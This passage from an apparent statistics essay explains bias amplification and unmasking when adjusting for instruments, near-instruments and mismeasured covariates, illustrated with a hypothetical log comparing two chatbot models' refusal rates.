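*The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) describes the same result in terms of imbalance, the difference in average U between units whose values of T differ by one. The imbalance is α_U, or 0.3, before adjustment and α_U / (1 − α_Z²), or 0.83, after it. Multiplying each by U's effect on the outcome, 0.3, gives the two biases, 0.09 and 0.25. Adjustment doesn't change U's effect on refusals, but it makes accounts that differ in their use of N differ much more in U.

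Pearl has a simpler version without noise. Let T = U + Z, with U and Z each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Accounts with T = 0 have U = 0. Accounts with T = 0.6 can have any U from 0 to 0.6, so their average U is 0.3. But if two accounts have the same Z and differ by 0.6 in T, they also differ by 0.6 in U, twice the average difference when Z isn't fixed.

The same thing happens in a matched study. Steiner and Kim consider units that receive treatment whenever Z + U passes some threshold. Among units with the same Z, every treated unit then has a higher U than every control, so matching on Z leaves no overlap in U between treated units and their possible matches. Without matching on Z, there would be some overlap. Ding and colleagues call it seemingly paradoxical that an observational study is more like a randomized experiment when the analyst does not adjust for the instrument. The paradox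 mostly goes away because adjusting for Z removes the variation in treatment that resembled random assignment.

Selecting units on the instrument has a similar effect to including it in a regression. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* (2025) discusses whether epidemiologists should exclude people who had no chance of being exposed. If they had no chance because of an instrument, excluding them can amplify any remaining confounding. The equivalent in a usage log would be dropping all accounts whose menus never offered N, which looks like ordinary data cleaning.

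With several covariates, α_Z² becomes R², the share of the variance of T that they explain together, and the multiplier is 1 / (1 − R²). Several weak covariates can therefore amplify the bias substantially. Ten uncorrelated instruments that each correlate at 0.25 with treatment would amplify the bias by only about 7% individually, but together they explain 62.5% of the variance and multiply the bias by 2.7. Wooldridge shows that regression adjustment using a propensity score built from instruments gives the largest bias of any regression-type estimator. Because a propensity score is designed to predict treatment as well as possible, it absorbs the largest amount of harmless variation.

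### A better use for an instrument

An analyst who knows that Z is an instrument can use it to estimate τ, which works much better than leaving it out or adjusting for it. Z correlates with Y only because it changes T, so dividing the correlation between Z and Y (α_Z τ) by the correlation between Z and T (α_Z) gives τ, however strong the unmeasured confounding is. Economists call this instrumental-variables estimation, and Bhattacharya and Vogt recommend it when an important confounder is missing. Its standard errors are larger because it uses only the variation in treatment that comes from Z.

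Pearl suggests using a trusted instrument, Z, to detect unmeasured confounding. If the estimate changes when the analyst adjusts for Z, unmeasured confounding is probably present. In the linear model, the analyst can also calculate the bias from the size of the change. In the worked example, adjustment moves the estimate by 0.16, and multiplying that by (1 − α_Z²) / α_Z², or 0.36 / 0.64, gives the original bias of 0.09.

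Both methods depend on knowing that Z has no other link to Y. Bhattacharya and Vogt stress that no statistical test can establish this. A menu that the company randomized is a good candidate for Z, but a customer's price tier isn't, because people who pay more probably ask for different things.

### When the covariate also affects the outcome

Gelman's doubt about true zeroes applies to instruments as much as to M-structures, so it is more useful to ask what happens when the covariate is a near-instrument.

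Call the covariate C, let it affect T by α_C and Y by β_C, and keep it independent of U. The raw comparison now contains two biases:

unadjusted bias = α_C β_C + α_U β_U

adjusted bias = α_U β_U / (1 − α_C²)

Adjusting for C removes the bias that C caused and amplifies the bias from U. The results below are for α_C = 0.8 and α_U = β_U = 0.3.

| Effect of C on the outcome (β_C) | Unadjusted bias | Adjusted bias |
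|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The adjusted bias is the same in every row because adjustment removes all of C's own contribution, whatever its size. The two effects balance when β_C is 0.2, so adjustment helps only above that value, and the analyst should leave C out below it.

Pearl derived the general break-even point. When all the coefficients are positive, adjusting for C reduces the bias if

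β_C / α_C > α_U β_U / (1 − α_C²).

The right-hand side is the bias that would remain after adjustment. In the worked example it is 0.25, so adjustment reduces bias if C's effect on the outcome is more than a quarter of its effect on treatment. If α_C were 0.3, a β_C of 0.03 would be enough. If α_C were 0.9, β_C would have to reach 0.43, which is more than U's effect on the outcome. Pearl calls meeting this condition "a tall order" for covariates that nearly determine the treatment, and concludes that the best predictors of treatment are the most dangerous bias amplifiers.

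He therefore advises analysts to rank covariates by their importance for the outcome and to discard those with strong effects on treatment but weak effects on the outcome. The algebra supports this advice, but it gives less support to a looser description in *Understanding Bias Amplification* (2011), where Pearl characterizes variables that act like instruments as those more strongly associated with the treatment than with the outcome. A covariate with α_C = 0.8 and β_C = 0.3 fits that description, but adjusting for it reduces the bias from 0.33 to 0.25. Analysts who excluded every covariate that fits the description would discard many useful confounders.

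Steiner and Kim restate the condition in terms of the two biases. If C and U push the estimate in the same direction, adjustment increases the total bias when

|α_U β_U| / |α_C β_C| > (1 − α_C²) / α_C².

When α_C is 0.9, the threshold is 0.23. If C causes 81% of the total bias and U causes 19%, adjusting for C leaves the total unchanged, because it removes C's share but multiplies U's by 5.26. When α_C is 0.1, U's bias would have to be 99 times C's to cancel the benefit of adjustment. (The article prints 101, but its formula gives 99.) The threshold is 1 when C explains half the variance of the treatment, at a correlation of about 0.71.

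An analyst who is confident that the biases have the same sign can calculate the most that adjustment could increase the total bias. Adjustment can multiply the original bias by at most 1 / (1 − α_C²), where α_C is the correlation between C and T and can be estimated from the data. Adjusting for a covariate that correlates at 0.3 with treatment can increase the bias by at most 10%, and could remove much more than that. Only the few covariates that predict treatment very well can increase the bias substantially, and an analyst can identify them from their correlations with treatment.

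### Biases that offset each other

That reassurance doesn't hold when C and U bias the comparison in opposite directions. Suppose experienced customers choose N more often and know how to word a request to avoid a refusal. Experience (C) then makes N look less prone to refusal than it is, while the unrecorded interest in malware (U) makes N look more prone to it. With α_C = 0.5 and β_C = −0.3, experience contributes −0.15 to the bias. U contributes +0.09 as before, so the raw comparison has a bias of only −0.06.

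Adjusting for experience removes the −0.15 and leaves U's bias, amplified to 0.09 / 0.75 = 0.12. The error has doubled in size and changed sign. Amplification accounts for only 0.03 of the change. The rest comes from removing one of two biases that had partly cancelled each other, which Middleton and colleagues call bias unmasking.

Steiner and Kim work out when this happens. If U's bias is larger than C's, adjustment always increases the total, because what was left after the partial cancellation must be smaller than U's bias alone. If U's bias is the smaller one, adjustment increases the total when

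|α_U β_U| / |α_C β_C| > (1 − α_C²) / (2 − α_C²).

The right-hand side is never more than one half, so adjustment increases the bias whenever U's bias is more than half of C's, however weakly C predicts treatment. When C predicts treatment strongly, a smaller ratio of U's bias to C's is enough. The next table compares the thresholds for the two cases.

| Correlation of C with treatment | Amplification multiplier | Threshold, biases of the same sign | Threshold, biases of opposite sign |
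|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 99 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 10.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

For covariates that predict treatment weakly or moderately, whether the biases from C and U have the same sign matters far more than the amplification. When the correlation between C and treatment is 0.3, adjusting for C does harm only if U's bias is at least ten times C's when the signs agree, but only about half of C's when they differ. An analyst can estimate the correlation from the log, but not the relative signs, because they depend on U, which the log doesn't contain.

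Biases from different covariates can also cancel exactly. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) gives an example with two independent binary covariates and no treatment effect, in which the unadjusted comparison is unbiased. Adjusting for either covariate alone produces a positive bias, and adjusting for both removes it. Adding covariates one at a time therefore doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. The example needs the covariates to interact in some way, because in the linear model with independent covariates the two single adjustments would leave biases of opposite sign.

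None of this is a good reason to omit a strong confounder in the hope that its bias will cancel another. To rely on cancellation, the analyst needs to know the sign and rough size of the bias from unrecorded variables. Steiner and Kim think partial knowledge is occasionally enough, for instance when all selection plausibly runs in one direction and the recorded covariates include the main confounders and no near-instruments. Otherwise, they say, it seems impossible to know whether adjustment has reduced the bias.

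### Covariates that are related to the unmeasured confounder

So far we have assumed that C is unrelated to U. In practice the two are often related, and people commonly expect that adjusting for C will also remove part of the bias from U. *Myers et al. Respond to "Understanding Bias Amplification"* raises this possibility for large electronic health databases. These can contain thousands of variables, many of which may be proxies for true confounders even when their relationships to treatment and outcome are uncertain.

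Steiner and Kim give the formula. If C and U have correlation ρ, then

unadjusted bias = α_C β_C + α_U β_U + ρ(α_C β_U + α_U β_C)

adjusted bias = α_U β_U (1 − ρ²) / [1 − (α_C + α_U ρ)²].

The correlation between C and U reduces the numerator of the bias, because adjusting for C now also adjusts for part of U. It can also shrink the denominator, which amplifies the remaining bias, because C now predicts treatment better, partly through U.

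Adjustment helps much more when the effects are modest. If α_C = α_U = 0.3, β_C = β_U = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it reduces the bias from 0.09 to 0.03. When C is a near-instrument, adjustment can increase the bias. Suppose α_C = 0.9, α_U = 0.15 and β_C = β_U = 0.1. Adjustment reduces the bias from 0.105 to 0.079 if C and U are uncorrelated, but raises it from 0.158 to 0.228 if their correlation is 0.5. In this example, adjusting for C is worse when C carries information about the missing confounder.

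Steiner and Kim emphasize that bias can increase even when C and U are almost perfectly correlated. This is true, but it requires an unusually predictable treatment. With α_C = 0.9, both β's at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives an increase only if C and U together determine more than 99% of the variation in treatment. Human customers' choices are almost never that predictable, but an automatic router's could be, since it may follow a fixed rule and the log may record only some of the rule's inputs.

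If ρ is negative while the other coefficients are positive, the correlation weakens the amplification, and eliminates it when α_C equals −α_U ρ. But a negative correlation also introduces offsetting terms. Steiner and Kim conclude that nobody can predict whether adjustment will help without knowing the signs and sizes of all five coefficients.

### Covariates measured with error

Analysts of chatbot logs seldom have an exact covariate. They have a classifier's guess at a prompt's topic, or a user's self-described occupation. Suppose the log contains C plus random error, and let γ be the reliability of this measure, meaning the share of its variance that comes from C itself. Returning to the case in which C and U are independent, Steiner and Kim find

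adjusted bias = [α_U β_U + α_C β_C (1 − γ)] / (1 − α_C² γ).

When C is measured with error, adjustment leaves a share 1 − γ of C's own bias in the estimate. It also amplifies the remaining bias less, because the noisy measure predicts treatment less well. As the reliability γ rises from 0 to 1, the estimate moves steadily from the raw comparison to the result for an exact covariate.

Whether adjusting for a noisy covariate is worse than adjusting for an exact one depends on whether the noise moves the estimate toward or away from the true effect. The table uses α_U = β_U = 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5.

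| Covariate | Unadjusted bias | Adjusted for the noisy measure | Adjusted for exact C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-instrument (α_C = 0.8, β_C = 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Strong confounder (α_C = 0.8, β_C = 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Offsetting confounder (α_C = 0.5, β_C = −0.3) | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Exact adjustment increases bias for the near-instrument and reduces it for the strong confounder, and adjusting for the noisy measure has a smaller effect in the same direction. In both of these rows the biases have the same sign, so measurement error changes only how much adjustment helps or harms. For the offsetting confounder, exact adjustment moves the bias from −0.06 to 0.12, while adjusting for the noisy measure happens to leave it near zero. At a reliability of 0.4 the bias would be exactly zero, but only by chance, and no one could recognize this from the data.

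An older and simpler view holds that adjusting for a badly measured confounder is at least better than not adjusting. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) traces this view to a 1980 paper by Sander Greenland, lists later proofs under various assumptions, and adds one for ordinal and continuous confounders. These results apply when the badly measured confounder is the only one, and Steiner and Kim's formula agrees with them in that case. With α_U β_U set to zero, the share of the bias that remains is (1 − γ) / (1 − α_C² γ), which is always below 1 but can be close to it. With α_C = 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5, about 74% of the bias remains.

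Balance checks won't reveal the problem, because after adjustment the groups match perfectly on the classifier's label even though 74% of the original imbalance in the true topic remains. Adjusting for more covariates can amplify this remaining imbalance, just as it amplifies the imbalance in U. With enough covariates, the groups may differ more on the true topic than they did before any adjustment.

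### When the treatment itself is recorded with error

A log can also record the wrong treatment, such as the model a customer requested when a fallback model wrote some of the answers. *Amplification of Bias Due to Exposure Measurement Error* (Richardson, Keil and Cole, 2021) shows that when treatment is measured with error, adjusting for a true confounder can increase the net bias even if there is no unmeasured confounder.

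Random measurement error in a continuous treatment shrinks its estimated effect towards zero. The estimate is the true effect multiplied by the share of the measured variation in treatment that is real. Adjusting for C removes the real variation that C caused but leaves all of the measurement error, so the real share falls and the estimate shrinks further. The mechanism is the same as when adjusting for an instrument, except that random error takes the place of U.

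Richardson and colleagues simulated groups of 20,000 people with a true effect of 1. In one set-up, each one-unit increase in the confounder raised the treatment by one unit, and the recording error had a variance of 1. The adjusted estimate was 0.50 however strongly the confounder affected the outcome. The unadjusted estimate was 0.66 when the confounder had no effect on the outcome and 0.58 when each unit of it lowered the outcome by 0.25. The two estimates were equal when it lowered the outcome by 0.5, and the unadjusted estimate fell to 0.33 when it lowered the outcome by 1. Adjustment therefore increased bias for a near-instrument and reduced it for a strong confounder, with a break-even point in between, much as in Pearl's model.

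In those simulations, the confounding and the recording error both pulled the estimate down. If the confounder had raised the outcome instead, the two errors would have offset each other. By the same algebra, if it had raised the outcome by 1, the raw estimate would have been exactly right, and adjusting for the confounder would have halved it.

The harm depends on the treatment having a real effect, since otherwise there is no effect to shrink. It also grows with the number of covariates adjusted for. In another simulation, five covariates each affected the treatment, and the confounding from four of them cancelled out in pairs. Adjusting for all five lowered the estimate from 0.86 to 0.50. The fifth covariate had no effect on the outcome, but adding it to the other four moved the estimate from 0.67 to 0.50.

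Many analysts decide whether a variable is a confounder by checking whether the estimate changes when they adjust for it. Richardson and colleagues warn that this check fails when the treatment is badly recorded, because the estimate also changes when adjustment makes the shrinkage worse.

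## Theory: does amplification hold for yes-or-no treatments and outcomes?

In a chatbot log, either N or O answered each prompt, and the answer either was a refusal or wasn't. The linear formula, which multiplies the bias by 1 / (1 − α_Z²), is not exact for such data. It assumes that a prominent menu entry shifts everyone's use of N by the same amount, but someone who already picks N 95% of the time can increase that by at most 5 percentage points. It also assumes that an interest in malware raises the refusal rate by the same amount whichever model answers. Without these assumptions, adjusting for an instrument still often increases the bias, but not always.

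### Pearl's counterexamples

Pearl kept the linear equation for T but let the effect of U on the outcome depend on T:

Y = f(T) + U × g(T) + noise.

Here f is the effect of the treatment, and g(t) is the strength of U's effect on Y when T = t. Write g′ for the slope of g. The unadjusted estimate of the treatment's effect near T = t then has the bias

B = α_U [g(t) + t g′(t)],

while among units with Z = z the bias is

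[B − α_U α_Z z g′(t)] / (1 − α_Z²).

In the linear model g is constant, so g′ is zero and the earlier formula applies. Otherwise the bias depends on z. Suppose g(t) = t, α_U = 0.3, α_Z = 0.5 and t = 1. The unadjusted bias is 0.6. Among units with Z = 2 it is 0.4, so adjusting for a perfect instrument reduces the bias. If g(t) = 1/t instead, the two parts of B cancel and the unadjusted comparison is unbiased, but the comparison among units with Z = 2 has a bias of 0.4.

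Pearl regards the second example as fragile, because the cancellation needs exactly that form of g. The cancellation also can't happen when the raw comparison is unbiased for a structural reason, such as U having no effect on the treatment.

Both examples concern a single value of the instrument, Z. Z has a mean of zero, so the extra term averages to zero over the whole population. In the first example, units with Z = −2 have a bias of 1.2, and the average bias is 0.8, which is worse than the unadjusted 0.6. In the second example, the average bias is zero. The counterexamples are therefore a reason for caution about subgroup estimates, but they provide little evidence about an averaged estimate or a binary treatment.

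### A theorem for binary treatments

Ding and colleagues proved a result for a binary treatment and any outcome. Z is again a perfect instrument, and the adjusted estimate averages the differences within levels of Z over the whole population. Writing P for "the probability that", the theorem has two conditions:

- **(a)** P(T = 1 | Z = z) never falls as z rises, P(T = 1 | U = u) never falls as u rises, and E[Y | T = t, U = u] never falls as u rises, for t = 0 and t = 1.
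- **(b)** E[Y | T = t, Z = z] never rises as z rises, for t = 0 and t = 1.

If both hold, then

adjusted estimate ≥ unadjusted estimate ≥ true effect.

The adjusted estimate is at least as far from the truth as the unadjusted one, and on the same side. If U lowers the outcome, the inequalities reverse but the conclusion is the same. Ding and colleagues also prove the ordering for the effects on the treated and on the controls, and for ratios of probabilities. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size.

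Condition (a) only requires the arrows in the diagram to have consistent signs. Condition (b) arises even though an instrument has no direct effect on the outcome, because T is a collider between Z and U and any comparison of the two models holds T fixed.

Suppose Z = 1 if the menu promotes N and U = 1 if the user is interested in malware. Among the prompts that N answered, those from menus that didn't promote N come disproportionately from interested users, who went looking for N. Among the prompts that O answered, those from menus that promoted N come disproportionately from uninterested users, because interested users were more likely to switch to N. In both groups, promotion is therefore associated with less interest in malware, and so with fewer refusals.

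Most of N's prompts come from promoted menus, where its refusal rate is lower. Adjusting for the menu gives the unpromoted ones more weight, which raises N's rate. The same reweighting gives O more prompts from promoted menus and lowers its rate, so the gap between the models widens. In symbols, let π(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z), let μ₁(z) and μ₀(z) be the refusal rates of N and O at Z = z, and let s be the share of prompts that N answered. Then

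adjusted − unadjusted = −cov(π, μ₁) / s − cov(π, μ₀) / (1 − s).

The log contains everything on the right-hand side, so an analyst can see which way adjustment moves the estimate. Whether the estimate moves towards the truth depends on U.

### When Z and U do not interact

Condition (b) follows from simpler assumptions about how users end up with a model. Let p₁₁ be the probability that N answers when Z = 1 and U = 1, p₁₀ the probability when Z = 1 and U = 0, and so on. Ding and colleagues show that either of two such assumptions implies condition (b) when Z and U each raise the chance of treatment and U raises the outcome.

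**No additive interaction** means p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 0, so the promoted menu adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of N for interested and uninterested users.

**No multiplicative interaction** means p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁. The promoted menu multiplies that chance by the same factor for both.

Each assumption guarantees a weaker pair of inequalities, which is all the proof needs when Z and U are binary:

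p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁) ≤ 1

(1 − p₁₁)(1 − p₀₀) / [(1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁)] ≤ 1.

The first ratio is the odds ratio between Z and U among treated units, and the second is the same ratio among controls. Both follow from the collider formula in the hospital example, with treatment in place of admission. With no additive interaction, the denominator of each ratio exceeds its numerator by (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀), which can't be negative if both causes raise the chance of treatment. With no multiplicative interaction, Z and U are unrelated among the treated and either negatively related or unrelated among the controls. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) proves the corresponding result for the selected group when one of the causes isn't binary, such as a menu with many possible layouts.

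Analysts usually model a binary treatment with logistic regression, which assumes neither of these things. In *The Directions of Selection Bias*, Jiang and Ding (2016) studied how two variables that affect selection into a sample become related within it. They proved that in a logistic model without an interaction term, two causes that act in the same direction become negatively related, to the same degree among selected and unselected units. Applying this result to the choice of model gives both inequalities.

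With interactions, the inequalities can fail. Nguyen and colleagues prove that two independent causes with positive effects on a collider are negatively related in at least one of its levels, but not necessarily both. According to Ding and colleagues, half of the possible combinations of the four probabilities satisfy both inequalities, which is correct if Z and U both raise the chance of treatment.

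### Three worked cases

Ding and colleagues give three numerical examples in which Z and U interact both additively and multiplicatively. In each example, Z and U are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. The table presents their numbers as chatbot data.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of N: promoted menu, interested user (p₁₁) | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of N: promoted menu, uninterested user (p₁₀) | 60% | 20% | 40% |
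| Chance of N: unpromoted menu, interested user (p₀₁) | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of N: unpromoted menu, uninterested user (p₀₀) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| N's refusal rate, interested / uninterested users | 8% / 6% | 3% / 2% | 4% / 4% |
| O's refusal rate, interested / uninterested users | 2% / 1% | 3% / 1% | 4% / 1% |
| Odds ratio of Z and U among N's prompts | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Odds ratio of Z and U among O's prompts | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
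| True effect | 0.0550 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |
| Unadjusted estimate | 0.0574 | 0.0076 | 0.0173 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.0584 | 0.0077 | 0.0172 |

In Case 1, N would refuse 7% of all prompts and O would refuse 1.5%, so the true effect is 5.5 percentage points. Interested users sent 59% of N's prompts and 43% of O's, so the raw refusal rates are 7.18% and 1.43%, a difference of 5.74 points.

Holding the menu fixed increases the bias from 0.24 to 0.34 points, or by 39%. With a promoted menu, interested users sent 57% of N's prompts and 33% of O's, and the refusal rates differ by 5.81 points. With an unpromoted menu, they sent 67% and 47%, and the difference is 5.86 points. The two differences average 5.84. The correlation between Z and T is 0.56, so the linear formula would predict growth of 45%. It is a fair approximation here even though its assumptions don't hold.

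In case 3, by contrast, adjustment reduces the bias. An interested user and a promoted menu each raise the chance of N from 10% to 40%, but together only to 50%. Among the prompts that O answered, interest is therefore more common with a promoted menu (45%) than with an unpromoted one (40%). N refuses 4% of prompts from either kind of user, so the mix of its users doesn't matter, and only the positive relation between interest and promotion among O's prompts affects the estimate. Adjustment raises O's refusal rate slightly and reduces the bias by about 5%.

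In Case 2, the relation among O's prompts is also positive, but the negative relation among N's prompts outweighs it, so adjustment still increases the bias. The inequalities are sufficient for amplification but not necessary.

### Regression and stratification can disagree

The exceptions also depend on how the analyst adjusts. Suppose U adds the same amount to the refusal rate whichever model answers. Because Z and U are independent, a linear regression of Y on T and Z multiplies the bias by exactly 1 / (1 − r_TZ²), even if every variable is binary and Z and U interact. Averaging the differences within levels of Z can change the bias by a different factor, because it weights the levels differently.

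For example, suppose interested users favour N only when the menu promotes it. With a promoted menu, N answers 60% of prompts from interested users and 40% of those from other users. With an unpromoted menu, it answers 10% of prompts from both groups. If interest adds 10 points to either model's refusal rate and half of all users are interested, the raw comparison has a bias of 1.19 points. Adjusting for the menu by regression increases the bias to 1.47 points, while averaging the within-menu comparisons reduces it to 1.00, because the comparison under the unpromoted menu has no bias. The two methods can disagree because some confounding remains after adjustment.

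*Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) examines regression when the covariate has a non-linear effect on the outcome. The analyst can still calculate the amplification factor from measured variables. But if the regression includes only a linear term for the covariate, some of the covariate's own confounding remains, which can determine whether adjustment helps overall.

### How often random numbers produce amplification

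A binary model of this kind has ten probabilities: one each for Z and U, four for the treatment and four for the outcome. Ding and colleagues drew all ten independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, calculated both estimates by averaging within levels of Z, and repeated this a million times. The adjusted estimate was further from the truth than the unadjusted one in 68% of draws. In the linear model, it would have been further in every case with any confounding.

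Like Ding and Miratrix's figures for the butterfly diagram, the 68% is a share of a parameter space, not a frequency in real studies. Z is a perfect instrument in every draw, whereas most covariates in a real log aren't instruments. Each draw also counts equally, whether adjustment changes the bias by twenty points or by a hundredth of a point.

The 68% figure would also hold if refusal rates were low, because drawing the four outcome probabilities between 0 and 10% would shrink every bias tenfold and leave the share unchanged. A bigger concern is that in half of the draws, U raises the outcome under one treatment and lowers it under the other, which would be strange if U were an interest in malware. Condition (a) excludes such cases, so the theorem is a better guide than the 68% when an analyst can defend the signs of the arrows.

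### Binary covariates with a direct effect on the outcome

If Z also affects refusals directly, the general theorem still holds, provided the outcome never falls as Z rises and condition (b) is true. But the absence of an interaction no longer guarantees condition (b), because the collider effect makes refusals fall as Z rises, the direct effect makes them rise, and either could be larger. Ding and colleagues conclude that the theorem is then of little practical use without strong knowledge of the size of the direct effect.

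Case 1 shows how small that effect can be. Suppose a promoted menu also adds a fixed amount to both models' refusal rates, perhaps because it suggests riskier uses. The adjusted bias stays at 0.34 points. The unadjusted bias grows by 0.56 times the added amount, because 82% of N's prompts come from promoted menus, compared with 26% of O's. Adjustment reduces the bias once the direct effect exceeds 0.17 points. By comparison, an interest in malware adds two points to N's refusal rate and one to O's. As in the linear break-even condition, the threshold depends on the strength of the unmeasured confounding, which is weak here.

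Another theorem in the paper makes no assumption about the diagram, so it also covers covariates with direct effects. It requires that, for each model, prompts it would refuse are at least as likely to reach N as prompts it would answer. It also requires that, among the prompts each model receives, refusals have a zero or negative covariance with the predicted probability of reaching N. An analyst can check the second requirement in the log, but the first requires a judgment about why people choose a model. If the first holds and the covariance is positive for both models, adjustment lowers an estimate that was too high, which helps unless it overshoots.

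### Odds ratios change even without bias

Analysts often report a binary outcome as an odds ratio from a logistic regression. *Frameworks for Estimating Causal Effects in Observational Settings* (2022) warns that the coefficient means something different after adjustment, even if the covariate is unrelated to the treatment. Suppose both models receive equal numbers of ordinary and sensitive prompts. O refuses 20% of the ordinary prompts and 50% of the sensitive ones, while N refuses 50% and 80%. The odds ratio is 4 for each kind of prompt. Across all prompts, O refuses 35% and N refuses 65%, so the odds ratio is 3.4.

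This comparison has no confounding, and both odds ratios are correct for what they describe. But an analyst who saw the odds ratio rise from 3.4 to 4 after adjustment might think that adjustment had removed confounding, or that adjusting for an instrument had amplified some bias. The difference in refusal rates is 30 percentage points both before and after adjustment, so it is a safer measure for judging the effect of adjustment.

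## Simulations and real data: how much harm adjustment does

The size of the harm depends on coefficients that involve unmeasured variables, so an analyst can't calculate it for a particular study. Some researchers instead simulate data with coefficients that look realistic for their field. Others use real data in which the treatment cannot have had any effect, so any estimate other than zero is an error.

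### M-bias in simulated cohorts

In *Implications of M bias in epidemiologic studies*, Liu, Brookhart and colleagues (2012) simulated large cohort studies with a binary treatment, an outcome, a collider M and two causes of M. They created 178 scenarios by varying how common the variables were and how strongly they were related. In the scenarios they considered realistic, adjusting for M biased the estimated effect by −2% to −5%, so an effect of 2.00 would be estimated as 1.90 to 1.96.

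Liu and colleagues found that the bias exceeded 15% when they raised one or both of the relative risks linking M to its causes to 8 or more. (A relative risk of 8 means that people with the cause are eight times as likely to have M.) They also simulated the butterfly case, in which M is both a confounder and a collider. Leaving M out to avoid M-bias then produced errors of more than 20%, at least four times the usual M-bias. They conclude that controlling for an important confounder should take priority over avoiding M-bias.

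Ding and Miratrix cite these simulations as support for their algebra. The two agree, as expected, because M-bias passes through four links in both. The result depends on those links being moderate. Few risk factors in epidemiology have a relative risk of 8, but membership of a specialist group can easily be eight times as common among people with the relevant interest.

### Instruments in simulated data

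In *Effects of adjusting for instrumental variables on bias and precision* (2011), Myers, Rassen and colleagues asked how much amplification matters to an analyst who can't tell whether a covariate is an instrument or a confounder. In two simulation studies, they adjusted for instruments, near-instruments and confounders, and recorded the bias and variance of the estimated effect of a binary treatment.

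Ding and colleagues write out the models for binary variables. Z equals 1 for half of the units, and in the additive version

P(T = 1 | U, Z) = α₀ + α_U U + α_Z Z

P(Y = 1 | U, T) = β₀ + β_U U + τT,

with positive coefficients. In the multiplicative version, each variable multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. Neither version has an interaction between Z and U, so the theorem for binary treatments guarantees that adjusting for Z increases the bias. The simulations could only reveal by how much.

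Myers and colleagues found that adjusting for an instrument or near-instrument could increase both bias and variance, but that in most scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error. They advise analysts to prioritize reducing unmeasured confounding, even at the risk of adjusting for an instrument.

An example of the additive model shows why the increase is often small. Suppose half of all units have U = 1, half receive treatment, and U raises the chance of treatment by 20 percentage points and the chance of the outcome by 10. The unadjusted bias is then 2.0 points. The table gives the results of a linear regression that also includes Z.

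| Average chance of treatment at Z = 0 and Z = 1 | Share of treatment variation due to Z | Adjusted bias | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 16% | 2.4 points | 9% |
| 15% and 85% | 49% | 3.9 points | 40% |

Adjusting for an instrument Z that raises the chance of treatment from 30% to 70% adds only 0.4 points to the bias. A binary treatment still varies a lot at either value of Z unless Z nearly determines it, so most of the harmless variation remains after adjustment. The standard error grows because adjustment leaves less variation in treatment. It increases by a factor of about 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of treatment variation that Z explains, while the bias increases by a factor of 1/(1 − R²).

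Instruments cause a further problem when an analyst weights each treated unit by the inverse of its estimated chance of treatment. A unit with a 30% chance gets a weight of 3.3, and one with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20. Including a strong instrument produces more very large weights, so a few units can dominate the estimate. Choi and Brookhart, in *Effects of Adjusting for Instrumental Variables on the Bias and Precision*, show that including an instrument makes such weighted estimators less accurate. They consider data in which some units have little or no chance of one of the treatments, as well as data without that problem.

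Bias amplification can also occur when treatment changes over time. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* (2022) simulated a treatment that people could receive in one or both of two periods. G-computation fits a model of the outcome and uses it to predict the average outcome under each treatment history. The true effects were 8.4 points for treatment in the first period only, 8.0 for the second only and 6.4 for both. Without an instrument in the model, the biases were 5.5, 4.3 and −4.0 points, respectively. Adding an instrument generally moved the estimates further from the truth, and the bias for each history was largest when the instrument strongly affected the corresponding treatment. The pattern was less clear with 500 people than with 10,000 or 200,000, and standard errors showed no clear trend.

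Some simulations show no visible harm from adjustment. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* compared people who had a disease with people who didn't, using five combinations of matching on an instrument and adjusting for it. All five had similar bias. Neither matching nor adjustment removed the unmeasured confounding or made it noticeably worse.

### Ten covariates that explain most of the confounder

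*Causal Simulation Experiments*, by Stokes, Steele and Shrier, simulates a model with one unmeasured confounder U and ten measured covariates. Each covariate affects both the treatment T and U, and affects the outcome Y only through them. Together the ten explain 90% of the variance of U, so an analyst who adjusts for all of them would expect to remove most of the confounding.

The simulation used 5,000 datasets of 5,000 units each, with a true effect of 0.7. The absolute bias was 0.43 for the raw comparison and 0.73 for the adjusted one. The adjusted estimate was further from the true effect in 4,990 of the 5,000 datasets and had the wrong sign in nearly 65% of them. It was also less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 0.02 for the raw estimate.

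Calculations from the published coefficients show how this happened. The ten covariates and U together determine about 99.5% of the variation in T. Only about 4% of that variation remains after adjustment, and the part of U that the covariates don't explain causes 87% of it. Adjustment removed nine-tenths of U's variance but an even larger share of the harmless variation in T.

The result therefore depends on how predictable the treatment is. The next table keeps all of their coefficients and increases only the random variation in T unrelated to U or the covariates.

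| Share of treatment variation that is random | Unadjusted bias | Adjusted bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (their simulation) | −0.43 | −0.74 |
| 3.5% | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 10% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| 50% | −0.22 | −0.03 |

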